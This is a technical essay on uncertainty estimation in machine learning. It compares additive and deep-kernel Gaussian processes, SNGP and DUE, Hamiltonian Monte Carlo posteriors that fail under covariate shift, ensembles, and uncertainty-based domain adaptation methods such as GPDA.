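The contrast between Gaussian processes and networks is also too simple, because a Gaussian process is only as local as its kernel. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, built kernels that generalise to distant inputs without any neural network. The simplest adds up one kernel per input dimension:

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ kᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

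Two inputs that share a value in one dimension are then correlated, however far apart they are in the others. The squared-exponential kernel instead multiplies the one-dimensional kernels, so a large difference in any one dimension removes the correlation.

To demonstrate the difference, Duvenaud and colleagues drew data from the sum of two sine waves, one along each axis, and restricted the training inputs to a small L-shaped region. The function had a peak far from that region, and the additive process recovered it. With a function of this form, the value at a distant corner follows from three values on the L:

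f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0)

The full method includes interactions of every order, from single dimensions up to all dimensions together (the ordinary squared-exponential kernel), and learns a weight for each order by maximising the marginal likelihood. The number of terms grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a recursion computes their sum in quadratic time.

The learned weights show how often real data have the simple structure that the shortcut requires. For each of four regression datasets, the table lists the order with the largest weight and the mean squared error of each kernel.

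| Dataset | Main order of interaction | Error, squared-exponential | Error, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | First (71% of the variance) | 0.157 | 0.089 |
| Servo | First (59%) | 0.126 | 0.110 |
| Housing | Third (81%) | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| Pumadyn-8nh | Eighth, the highest possible (99.5%) | 0.317 | 0.316 |

The additive kernel helps most where single dimensions account for most of the variation, and makes almost no difference where all eight inputs interact. Even on the concrete data, a model with only the first-order terms had an error of 0.149, so the interactions still mattered. Duvenaud and colleagues suggest that additive kernels may suit covariate shift. The L-shaped example supports this, but the experiments on real datasets used ordinary train–test splits, so they did not test it.

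Jean and colleagues used an additive kernel of this kind for African villages, summing one kernel on satellite-image features and another on location. Adding the location kernel to the image-only version raised the error reduction from 4.6% to 17.9% in Nigeria and from 12.1% to 25.2% in Uganda, but lowered it from 15.5% to 10.0% in Tanzania. Location is new information, so the additive form accounts for only part of the gains.

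### GPDA's kernel is not local

GPDA's kernel is the inner product of two inputs' learned features, φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). If the features are the ten extras plus a constant, this Gaussian process is exactly the linear model that needs only 11 prices. It extrapolates linearly in feature space and does not weight training examples by how near they are. The network could still learn local features, such as one that responds to a single cluster of images, but the kernel does not encourage this.

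The variance is not local either. GPDA computes it as Σᵢ sᵢφᵢ², where sᵢ is the variance of weight i, so doubling all of an image's features quadruples its variance. The table compares this with a squared-exponential kernel in a regression example with two features and one training example, at (2, 0). The noise variance, the prior variance of each weight in the inner-product model, and the prior variance and length scale of the squared-exponential kernel are all 1.

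| Features of the new input | Distance from the example | Variance, inner product | Variance, squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.80 | 0.82 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.99 |
| (4, 0) | 2 | 3.20 | 0.99 |

With the squared-exponential kernel, the variance is lowest at the training example and rises with distance in every direction, whereas with the inner product it is lowest at the origin, where there are no data. An input that activates no features has a score of zero for every class, whatever the weights, so its variance is zero even though its scores don't distinguish between the classes.

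The inner-product variance gives some indication of novelty. It rises from 0.80 to 1.80 when an input activates the second feature, which the training example did not activate. But it measures distance from the origin, weighted by how little the labels determine each direction, so it can be low for an input that is far from every source image but near the origin.

The choice of kernel changes what a variance penalty does. Jean and colleagues designed theirs to draw unlabelled inputs towards labelled ones. In the table, a squared-exponential kernel would make the penalty favour moving an input from (1, 0) to the training example at (2, 0), since the variance falls from 0.82 to 0.50. With the inner product, the same move raises the variance from 0.20 to 0.80. The means also double, which widens the lead over the next class, so GPDA's full loss might still favour the move because of its margin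 term. Jean and colleagues also tried polynomial kernels, of which the inner product is the simplest, and found them generally worse than the squared-exponential kernel, but they give no figures and their tasks were regression.

A small change would make GPDA's kernel depend on distance. If we scale each image's features to length 1, then

φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) = 1 − ½‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²

and the correlation falls as the features move apart. GPDA's formulas contain no such step. Batch normalisation doesn't do it, because it leaves the length of each image's feature list free.

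*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty methods, gives the variance of SNGP, another distance-sensitive method, as φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output weights. GPDA's formula is the special case in which Σ is diagonal, but the two methods use different features φ. SNGP computes φ by passing the network's output h through a layer of cosines, √(2/D) cos(Wh + b), with D features and random weights W that stay fixed during training. The squared length of φ stays close to 1 for every input, and the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors approximates a squared-exponential kernel.

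### Keeping unfamiliar inputs apart

A distance-sensitive output layer is of little use if the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. Because of this feature collapse, a standard deep kernel did no better than chance at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also show the collapse in two dimensions, using two classes of points surrounded by a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line and gave a point from an empty region the same features as training data.

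They argue that the training objective causes the collapse, because features that lie along a line reduce the objective's complexity term. This argument assumes that the fit term stays constant, which Wilson and colleagues dispute. The collapse is well documented, but its cause and size are less certain. Another deep kernel with the same type of unconstrained network scored 0.876 on the house-number test, where 0.5 is chance.

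Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) to deal with both halves of the problem. Its output layer is the Gaussian process with random cosines. Its hidden layers have to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition, which requires the distance between two inputs' features to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs:

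L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖, with L₁ > 0

The lower limit rules out collapse, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

SNGP enforces the condition with residual layers, each of which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Spectral normalisation limits the size of the layer's weights so that g stretches any distance by at most a factor c. If c is below 1, the correction cannot cancel the difference between two inputs, and the layer multiplies their distance by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. With c = 0.5, two inputs at a distance of 1 end up between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after one layer, and between 0.125 and 3.375 apart after three.

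In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) tested spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process, separately and together, on two interlocking crescents of points. With spectral normalisation alone, the features improved but the network was still confident far from the data. With the Gaussian process alone, it was still confident near a cluster of unfamiliar points, because the features had collapsed. Only the combination gave low confidence away from the training data.

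DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, keeps the constraint but replaces the random cosines with inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that summarise the training data. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. With inducing points, the variance in empty regions does not shrink as the training set grows. The table compares these methods on the same type of network.

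| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Score for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.2 | 0.932 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 0.940 |
| DUE | 95.6 | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary networks | 96.6 | 0.967 |

The ordinary network already scores 0.932, so most of the rise from 0.498 to 0.959 only recovers what the unconstrained deep kernel lost. DUE's gain over the ordinary network is 0.026. Neither Gaussian process improves accuracy, and DUE lowers it by 0.6 points. This result gives no sign that interpolating between neighbours helps a good network choose the right class, but it doesn't rule out a benefit under domain shift, because the test images come from the same distribution as the training images.

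### How much distance can a network preserve?

The guarantee behind these methods is weaker in practice than in theory. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) proves that no network with fewer outputs than inputs can be bi-Lipschitz. DUE, for example, reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. The paper also notes that most of these methods work better with c above 1, where the argument from residual layers fails. DUE uses 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

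Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that a network can approximately preserve distances even after a large reduction in dimension. The two positions are compatible if images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, because the network then only has to preserve distances between plausible images. In that case, the good results depend on the data as well as the constraint.

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that spectral normalisation preserves Euclidean distance between inputs, and that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Liu, Lin and colleagues expect the constraint to preserve meaningful differences more than pixel-level ones, because the upper limit makes features less sensitive to small, meaningless changes. But the lower limit applies to every change, including a shift of a few pixels.

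GPDA has no such constraint, and its batch normalisation works against one. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that 95% of the batch-normalisation scaling factors in trained residual networks stretched distances, some by a factor of about 12.

Adding the constraint to GPDA would not obviously improve it, however. SNGP and DUE are meant to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, whereas adaptation succeeds when photographs of trucks get the same features as renderings of trucks. A network that preserved the pixel distance between renderings and photographs would keep the two domains apart. Feature collapse is a failure when a classifier of animals and vehicles is given a house number, but adaptation between domains that share their classes aims for some collapse. The danger is that photographs of trucks collapse onto renderings of buses, and neither the variance nor the distance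 can be used to distinguish this error from correct alignment.

The difference in aims is explicit in the theory behind SNGP. Liu, Lin and colleagues show that the best prediction against the worst possible labelling of unfamiliar inputs is to trust the classifier on familiar inputs and give every class the same probability on the rest. For *VisDA*'s photographs, every class would get a probability of one twelfth. In the 2022 version, they concede that this is too cautious when unfamiliar inputs resemble the known classes, as pickup trucks resemble trucks.

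### Distance is not the same as risk

Even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would not show where a classifier is likely to be wrong. Slavutsky and Blei compare two training sets for a classifier with one input and a single decision boundary. When the training inputs lie near the boundary, the classifier locates it accurately and so also does well on distant inputs, which fall clearly on one side. But it does badly in the middle if the training inputs lie only at the extremes. A distance measure would assign high uncertainty to the inputs far from the training data in both cases.

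They tested the second case in a simulation. The probability of a positive label rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as the input went from 0 to 1, and they removed all training examples with inputs between 0.3 and 0.7. A good method should be least certain in that gap. DUE predicted the labels well, but its variance rose at the edges, where training data were most plentiful. SNGP's variance was higher in the gap, but its predictions were consistently too low. Both methods used a small network with one hidden layer, so larger networks may not fail in the same way. But the variance of a distance-aware method evidently doesn't always increase with distance from the training data, even in one dimension.

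Slavutsky and Blei's method, VIDS, makes the prior over the weights depend on the new inputs. It was more accurate than SNGP and DUE in all six of their image experiments, which used blurred or low-contrast CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of celebrities. Those comparisons don't include an ordinary network, so we can't tell from them whether SNGP and DUE improved accuracy under shift.

The DUE paper reports a more encouraging result on a medical benchmark, where the task is to predict how much a treatment would help a given child. In a version with added covariate shift, the method referred half of the cases to an expert and predicted the rest. The error was 1.63 when it chose the cases to refer at random and 1.05 when it chose those with the highest variance. Variance was therefore a useful guide to error on this dataset, which has about 750 children and no images. An ensemble of five networks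 improved almost as much, from 1.74 to 1.19.

Researchers were still working on feature collapse in 2025 and 2026. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an obstacle to estimating uncertainty from a single pass through a network. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still relies on spectral normalisation and residual connections to prevent it. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) instead meta-learns a deep kernel that encodes a scientific theory of the data. With 1,400 observations, a Gaussian process with an ordinary squared-exponential kernel had almost no uncertainty near the data, while the meta-learned kernel's uncertainty band was still wide enough to contain a substantial share of the observations. None of these papers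 addresses whether the Gaussian process makes an adapted classifier more accurate.

### Deep kernels can overfit more than plain networks

If local interpolation gave deep networks an extra advantage, a network with a Gaussian process on top (a deep kernel) should generalise better than the same network without one. Ober and colleagues compared the two at equal depth on several real datasets. With full-batch training on five regression datasets, both overfitted badly, and the deep kernel was worse in most cases.

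On images, the outcome depended on the batch size. One task was to estimate age from photographs of faces, using a deep kernel initialized from a trained network.

| | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective (ELBO, higher is better) | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Log-likelihood on training faces | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Log-likelihood on test faces | −4.74 | −10.43 |
| Error on test faces | 0.38 | 0.34 |

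Larger batches improved the training objective and the average error, but made the model overconfident and its predicted distributions much worse on new faces. Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernels work mainly because the noise from small batches limits overfitting, not because the marginal likelihood does. GPDA trains its network on the same kind of objective and so has the same risk, though its fairly small batches of 32 images per domain lower it.

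An ordinary network and a deep kernel, trained for the same amount of time on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, both classified 79% of test images correctly. The log-likelihood was −2.30 for the network and −1.13 for the deep kernel, so the Gaussian process made the probabilities much better without changing the accuracy. This fits the results for SNGP and DUE on the same dataset.

Wilson and colleagues suggest either freezing a pre-trained network or using a conditional form of the marginal likelihood, which scores later data given earlier data. They report that the conditional form helps most on small datasets. Freezing the network would remove the risk of overfitting it through the marginal likelihood, but GPDA cannot do this because its target loss works only by changing the features.

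There is also some evidence that local interpolation can beat deep kernels. On the three regression datasets that suited nearest-neighbour methods, a plain nearest-neighbour predictor with 100 labels did better than Jean and colleagues' deep kernel with its variance penalty. With 300 labels, it did so on one of the three. Interpolation seems to help only if distances between the original inputs are meaningful, which they are not for pixels.

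### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A first test would be to freeze the features of a trained GPDA network and replace its output layer with a nearest-neighbour classifier, then with a linear one. If both are as accurate on the target images as the original layer, the gain comes from the features and not from how GPDA turns them into labels. This is likely because Kim and colleagues' plots of the learned features show tight clusters in which the two domains overlap, and almost any classifier works on well-separated clusters.

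That test would not show which kernel led training to such good features. To find out, one could adapt the four-way comparison of Liu, Padhy and colleagues by training four versions of GPDA, combining an inner-product or squared-exponential kernel with α at 0 or 2. All four would need the same network, optimiser and average margin, and each would need several runs. If local interpolation causes the gain, the squared-exponential versions should perform better. If they don't, the explanation based on neighbours would have little remaining support, since GPDA's own kernel does not interpolate.

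The choice of target images matters as much as the choice of kernel. Rendered images let an experimenter control shape, angle, lighting and background, and build two target domains from the same objects. The first would contain angles between those in the source, where a local learner should do well. The second would contain only familiar angles, lighting and backgrounds, but in combinations that the source omits. A local learner should do badly on these combinations, while a distributed representation should do well if the factors combine simply. Real photographs would form a third target domain, to test whether either advantage survives a change in something the source images hold constant.

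## Does averaging over a posterior make a classifier robust by itself?

GPDA needs unlabelled target images for training. A posterior learned from source data alone might be enough if averaging the predictions of many classifiers drawn from it cancels out their separate mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Until 2021 this was hard to test, because all practical methods only approximate a neural network's posterior, and any failure could have come from the approximation.

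In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) nearly removed that excuse. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on ResNet-20, a 20-layer residual network, using 512 specialised processors. Drawing 720 networks from the posterior for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The Bayesian average was over 5 points more accurate than the single MAP network on ordinary test images, but on the most heavily pixelated images it scored 44%, against 69% for the MAP network. Across 16 kinds of corruption, it was the worst of the five methods compared.

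Although the posterior was bad at classifying unfamiliar images, it was still fairly good at flagging them. The confidence of its averaged predictions separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with a score of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for a deep ensemble and 0.5 for chance.

HMC is exact only in the limit of infinitely long runs. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the same samples and found that separate runs differed in accuracy by up to 8% on some corruptions. So the runs had not fully converged, but a difference of that size would not explain a 25-point gap.

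The failure also appears in smaller networks. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested it on SVHN's house numbers. The Bayesian average was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than either a single MAP network or an ensemble of ten. Bayesian averaging did not do worse in every test. With a fully connected network, all the methods were about equally accurate on SVHN. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a second collection of natural photographs, the Bayesian average was more accurate than the single network, though not the ensemble.

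### Pixels that are always black

MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, and some pixels near the border are black, with value zero, in every training example. A network multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results in a hidden unit, so the weight on an always-black pixel never affects a prediction during training.

Izmailov and colleagues turn this into a lemma. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and let W₋ stand for all the other weights. If input i is zero in every training example and the prior makes wᵢⱼ independent of W₋, then

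p(W | D) = p(W₋ | D) × p(wᵢⱼ)

The proof works like Seeger's for unlabelled inputs. The weight wᵢⱼ does not occur in the likelihood, so it keeps its prior distribution however much data there is. A network drawn from the posterior therefore has a random value for this weight. Under a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the MAP value is zero, so the MAP network ignores the pixel.

The weights on a pixel that was always black in training affect the output only when that pixel is nonzero. Suppose a test image has noise with a standard deviation of 3, as in one of the paper's tests, and 100 of its pixels were always black in training. Each weight in the MNIST experiments had a prior variance of 1/100, which the weights on these pixels keep in the posterior. The pixels' contribution to a hidden unit therefore has a variance across the posterior of about 100 × 9 × 1/100 = 9, or a standard deviation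 of 3. The units are rectifiers, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 37% of the networks, this contribution switches off a unit whose total would otherwise be 1, and it switches on a unit whose total would otherwise be −1 just as often.

Averaging over networks does not cancel this effect. The random weights are as often positive as negative, but a rectifier cuts off the negative half. The unit that should output 0 therefore outputs 0.76 on average, and the one that should output 1 outputs 1.76. Later layers then receive totals that did not occur in training. Drawing more networks only estimates this distorted average more precisely. On MNIST digits with altered brightness, a fully connected Bayesian network was 23.7% accurate with 10 samples and 23.4% with 1,200.

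### Linear dependencies

Always-black pixels would be easy to delete. The lemma extends, though, to any linear relation that holds throughout the training data. Take two neighbouring pixels that are equal in every training image. Their joint contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

The last term is zero in training, so the labels determine w₁ + w₂ but give no information about w₁ − w₂. In general, if every training input satisfies Σ cᵢxᵢ = c₀ for some constants c, and the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, the matching combination of weights has a posterior equal to its prior. The MAP network sets that combination to zero, but the Bayesian average integrates over its prior, which changes the average whenever a test input breaks the relation.

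Convolutional networks apply the same few weights to every small patch of an image, so for them the relations have to hold within patches. Corruptions that break these relations should therefore hurt performance. The Bayesian network still performs well when a digit is shifted sideways, which leaves the patches unchanged. It performs much worse under random noise, which breaks every relation between neighbouring pixels.

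Izmailov and colleagues tested the mechanism directly by adding noise to MNIST digits only along chosen directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least harmed the Bayesian average but barely affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the images vary most. I find this convincing for noise on small networks. The same mechanism plausibly explains the 25 points ResNet-20 lost on pixelated photographs, but that is an extrapolation.

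The argument also implies that a Bayesian network should be less accurate than a MAP network when the training set is tiny, even without domain shift, because a few images satisfy many linear relations by chance. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network scored 53.4% and the MAP network 66.4%. With 1,000, both scored about 90%.

### Why cruder methods escape

The MAP network is safe because the prior peaks at zero, which also happens to be the value at which a weight does no harm. It also helps that training usually starts from small weights, because a weight that never affects the fit keeps its initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. When Izmailov and colleagues started from larger weights and left out weight decay, the network became less robust to most corruptions.

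A deep ensemble averages several networks of this kind, so it has the same zeros. Monte Carlo dropout switches off parts of one such network. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights from the last stages of training and stays close to a single such network.

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. For the two equal pixels, this makes w₁ − w₂ as certain as w₁ + w₂. The same defect hid GPDA's uncertainty about features that always occur together, but here it protects accuracy. It doesn't protect against always-black pixels, because their weights are independent of the rest and mean-field inference leaves them random, as HMC does. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a fully connected network trained on MNIST.

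| Test digits | MAP | Mean-field | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed size | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Mean-field inference falls between the other two on noise, as the theory predicts. The theory does not explain why it outperforms MAP on brightness and stripes.

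Models that are linear in their random weights avoid this failure for a different reason. In Bayesian linear regression, a weight whose posterior is the same as its prior has a mean of zero, so it adds to the variance of a prediction without changing the mean, which equals the MAP prediction. The same holds for GPDA because its posterior covers only the last layer. An unfamiliar feature raises the variance of the scores, which serves as a warning, but doesn't change their means. The failure of fully Bayesian networks is therefore not evidence against GPDA.

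### Changing the prior

If the problem is that some weights keep their prior, the obvious fix is a better prior. The *EmpCov* prior, also from Izmailov and colleagues, gives the first layer's weights the distribution N(0, αΣ + εI), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and ε is small. For two pixels that always agree and have unit variance, the prior variance is 2α + ε in the direction of their sum and only ε in the direction of their difference. Weights that the data cannot determine therefore stay near zero. EmpCov applies Seeger's remedy, which is to let the prior depend on the inputs, to source inputs.

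With the convolutional network on MNIST, *EmpCov* raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10 it made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles, although a single MAP network still did better on images with altered contrast.

The *EmpCov* prior made little difference to the MNIST network on brightness and fog, which both raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant c to every pixel adds c times the sum of a filter's weights to its output, and *EmpCov* does not keep that sum small. A second prior, *SumFilter*, pulls the sum towards zero. With it, the network matched or beat MAP on all but two MNIST corruptions, though *SumFilter* did not help with Gaussian noise.

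Each prior thus depends on a guess about the coming shift. *EmpCov* rests on the assumption that a classifier can ignore directions in which the source inputs hardly vary and should put large weights on the others. In one test, ten extra pixels revealed the correct label in training but not afterwards. Those pixels varied a lot, so *EmpCov* allowed larger weights on them, and the accuracy of a fully connected network fell from 90.8% to 87.0%.

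Sharpening the posterior is a less targeted fix. It means raising the posterior to the power 1/T, with T below 1, which multiplies the variance of any weight whose posterior is still its Gaussian prior by T. At T = 0.01, these weights are typically a tenth as large. Sharpening improved accuracy under noise, but the average gain over all corruptions was slight, and on MNIST the sharper posterior did worse on the brightness and stripes corruptions.

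### A prior that depends on the new input

VIDS, the method of Slavutsky and Blei whose prior depends on the new input, uses no target data in training. With two classes, the logarithm of the prior is a sum over all the source inputs plus the new one, and each contributes

log p + log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of the first class. This is −1.4 when p is 0.5 and −4.6 when p is 0.99, so the prior favours classifiers that are undecided. The labels pull the classifier away from indecision on source inputs, but there is no label to do so at the new one. A weight that the source data left free can therefore no longer take values that would make the new prediction extreme.

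At full weight, this prior is very strong. It adds one count of each of the two possible labels for every source input, and the data add another count of the observed label, so a flexible classifier would do best to give each observed label a probability of only 2/3. In the experiments, Slavutsky and Blei multiply the penalty for departing from the prior by between 0.001 and 0.01. It is unclear how much the prior contributes at that weight.

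Computing a fresh posterior for every input would take too long, so a neural network learns to produce one. It takes the features of the new input and the average features of the source data, and outputs a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. To imitate domain shift, Slavutsky and Blei train the network on small random samples of the source data, whose make-up differs by chance from that of the full set. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will resemble the target domain. The proof assumes that the source contains every kind of input found in the target, so it doesn't cover a pixel that is always black in the source but lights up in the target.

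In a simulated regression with training inputs between 0 and 0.5 and test inputs between 0 and 1, VIDS had an error of 0.068, against 0.081 for the next best method and 0.110 for DUE. In a simulated classification with a gap in the training data, it reached 90.0%, as did one other method. Its better results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images come from an easier setting than Izmailov's, because a tenth of the training images already had the corruption being tested. None of the comparisons includes HMC or a deep ensemble, so they don't test whether VIDS repairs the failure described above.

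### What larger comparisons found

Most people who use Bayesian neural networks use approximations, which have a better but uneven record. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared more than a dozen methods, first using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with the HMC samples from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues as the reference. The table's last column gives the total variation distance between each method's predicted probabilities and HMC's under the heaviest corruption. A distance of 0 means the probabilities are identical.

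| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, heaviest corruption (%) | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single MAP network | 92.5 | 68.9 | 0.39 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 73.3 | 0.31 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0 | 72.8 | 0.23 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7 | 62.9 | 0.28 |
| Bayes by Backprop (mean-field) | 89.8 | 58.4 | 0.35 |
| SNGP | 91.7 | 65.7 | 0.35 |
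| HMC | 90.3 | 59.2 | 0 |

The single network is more accurate than HMC even on clean images here, the reverse of the original result. The training recipes must therefore differ, and the accuracies are not strictly comparable. The drop in accuracy is a fairer measure. HMC loses 31 points, the single network 24 and the deep ensemble 21.

Dropout loses 30 points and Bayes by Backprop loses 31, so a cruder approximation does not necessarily avoid the loss. Closeness to the exact posterior does not predict accuracy either. The ensemble of SWAG models is far closer to HMC than Bayes by Backprop is, and 14 points more accurate.

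Corruptions like these are artificial, so Seligmann and colleagues tested real shifts with WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data come from new places, times or people. One task is to estimate the wealth of African regions from satellite pictures. The score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and true wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. A single network scored 0.67 on data like its training data and 0.49 after the shift, while a deep ensemble scored 0.52 after the shift. If the gain is real, averaging recovered about a sixth of the drop, but the margin of error was larger than the gain.

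### Pretrained networks

For the other five WILDS tasks in the comparison, the models start from pretrained networks, which is how most people now build classifiers. Three of these tasks use images: animals photographed by cameras in new locations, satellite pictures from later years, and cells from new laboratory batches. On all three, an ensemble of models trained by any one method was more accurate than a single model trained by that method, even though the ensemble's members started with the same pretrained weights except in their last layers. Most variational methods did clearly worse than an ordinary network on the cell images.

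The results were nearly reversed on the two text tasks, which use DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to detect toxic comments and predict the star ratings of product reviews. Ensembles gave no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that members starting from the same weights end up nearly identical, so averaging them would change little. The most accurate methods were variational, among them Bayes by Backprop applied only to the last layer, which uses the same family of posterior as GPDA.

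Weaker regularisation does not fully explain the advantage of Bayes by Backprop, which stayed ahead on the toxic comments even when the ordinary network's accuracy was improved by reducing its weight decay. Last-layer versions of dropout and SWAG did worse on the reviews, so restricting the uncertainty to the last layer was not enough. But both tasks use the same small language model, and I would not assume the result carries over to models thousands of times larger.

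Seligmann and colleagues conclude that Bayesian fine-tuning of the last layers improves accuracy on shifted data with little extra computation, and often matches methods designed for domain shift. But the best method varied across tasks, and without target labels one cannot tell in advance which it will be.

### Are ensembles more than a larger network?

Deep ensembles come closest to being consistently the best method on images. The usual explanation is that their members make different mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, accept that ensembles help but dispute that this diversity gives any special protection against shift.

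When ordinary networks' accuracy on shifted images is plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, the points fall almost on a straight line. A method with special robustness would lie above it. Abe and colleagues plotted 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, then added ensembles of four. The ensembles fell on the same line, as did ensembles that mixed different architectures. Ensembles do better on shifted images, but only by as much as their accuracy on familiar images predicts, so a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images would do about as well.

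In the original experiments, HMC was more accurate than an ordinary network on familiar images but less accurate on corrupted ones. This puts it below the line, which makes the result look even stranger.

Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both improved on a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. This doesn't contradict Seligmann and colleagues, who used a single network of the same size as each ensemble member as their baseline. The two groups differ on which baseline an ensemble should have to beat. Training a good network four times is still a dependable improvement for someone who already has one and cannot easily train a larger one.

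Averaging has an exact value, and it bears on variance penalties. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, so lower is better. For any input and any label,

average score of the members − score of their average = variance

where the variance is that of the predicted probabilities, summed over classes. If two members give the correct class of a two-class problem probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their scores are 0.02 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.26. Their average, 0.7, scores 0.18. The difference of 0.08 is the variance. A penalty that removes the variance therefore also removes everything that averaging had gained, and it pays only if the individual classifiers improve by more than that.

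On tabular data the gain can be much larger than on images. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) predicted Californian house prices after moving the most extreme values of two inputs from the training data to the test set. A deep ensemble's error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18, while a single network's rose to 0.54. Monte Carlo dropout did no better than the single network. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs, matched the deep ensemble. On a diabetes dataset, the same kind of shift barely changed any method's error, and all the methods tied.

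The variance identity also holds for squared errors, which explains the Californian result. The ensemble's squared error was about 0.03, and the variance among its members' predictions was 0.39. Nearly all of a typical member's squared error therefore came from differences between the members' predictions, and averaging removed it. Averaging helps most when networks extrapolate beyond their data in different directions.

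## Should uncertainty about target data be lowered, used as a weight, or raised?

Suppose 75% of the classifiers drawn from a posterior label a target photograph a car and 25% label it a truck. GPDA would change the photograph's features to make almost all the classifiers agree. Other methods give that photograph less weight in training, make each classifier more confident while letting them disagree, or push the classifiers further apart. The best choice depends on how often the majority is right about photographs like this one. The table gives the log loss for three stated probabilities of "car".

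| Stated probability of "car" | Loss if it is a car | Loss if it is a truck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (uncertainty lowered) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.75 (left alone) | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 (raised) | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the majority is right about more than 92% of such photographs, a confidence of 0.99 has the lowest average loss of the three. A confidence of 0.75 is best between 63% and 92%, and 0.50 is best below 63%. Nobody can measure that percentage without target labels, so each method relies on an assumption about it. Changing the stated confidence doesn't correct any predicted labels, so accuracy improves only if the method also improves the features or the classifier.

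### Learning less from uncertain photographs

Roy, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-guided Source-free Domain Adaptation*, use uncertainty as a weight. They work on the source-free version of the problem, where privacy rules or the size of the files prevent anyone from using the source data again, and only the trained model is available. Their starting point is SHOT-IM, a method that freezes the model's last layer and trains the feature network on target images to minimise

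average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction

The first term favours a confident prediction for every image, and the second an even spread of images over the classes. The method treats all images alike, including those that the source model confidently misclassifies. Such mistakes are common far from the source data because the scores of a ReLU network tend to keep growing with distance.

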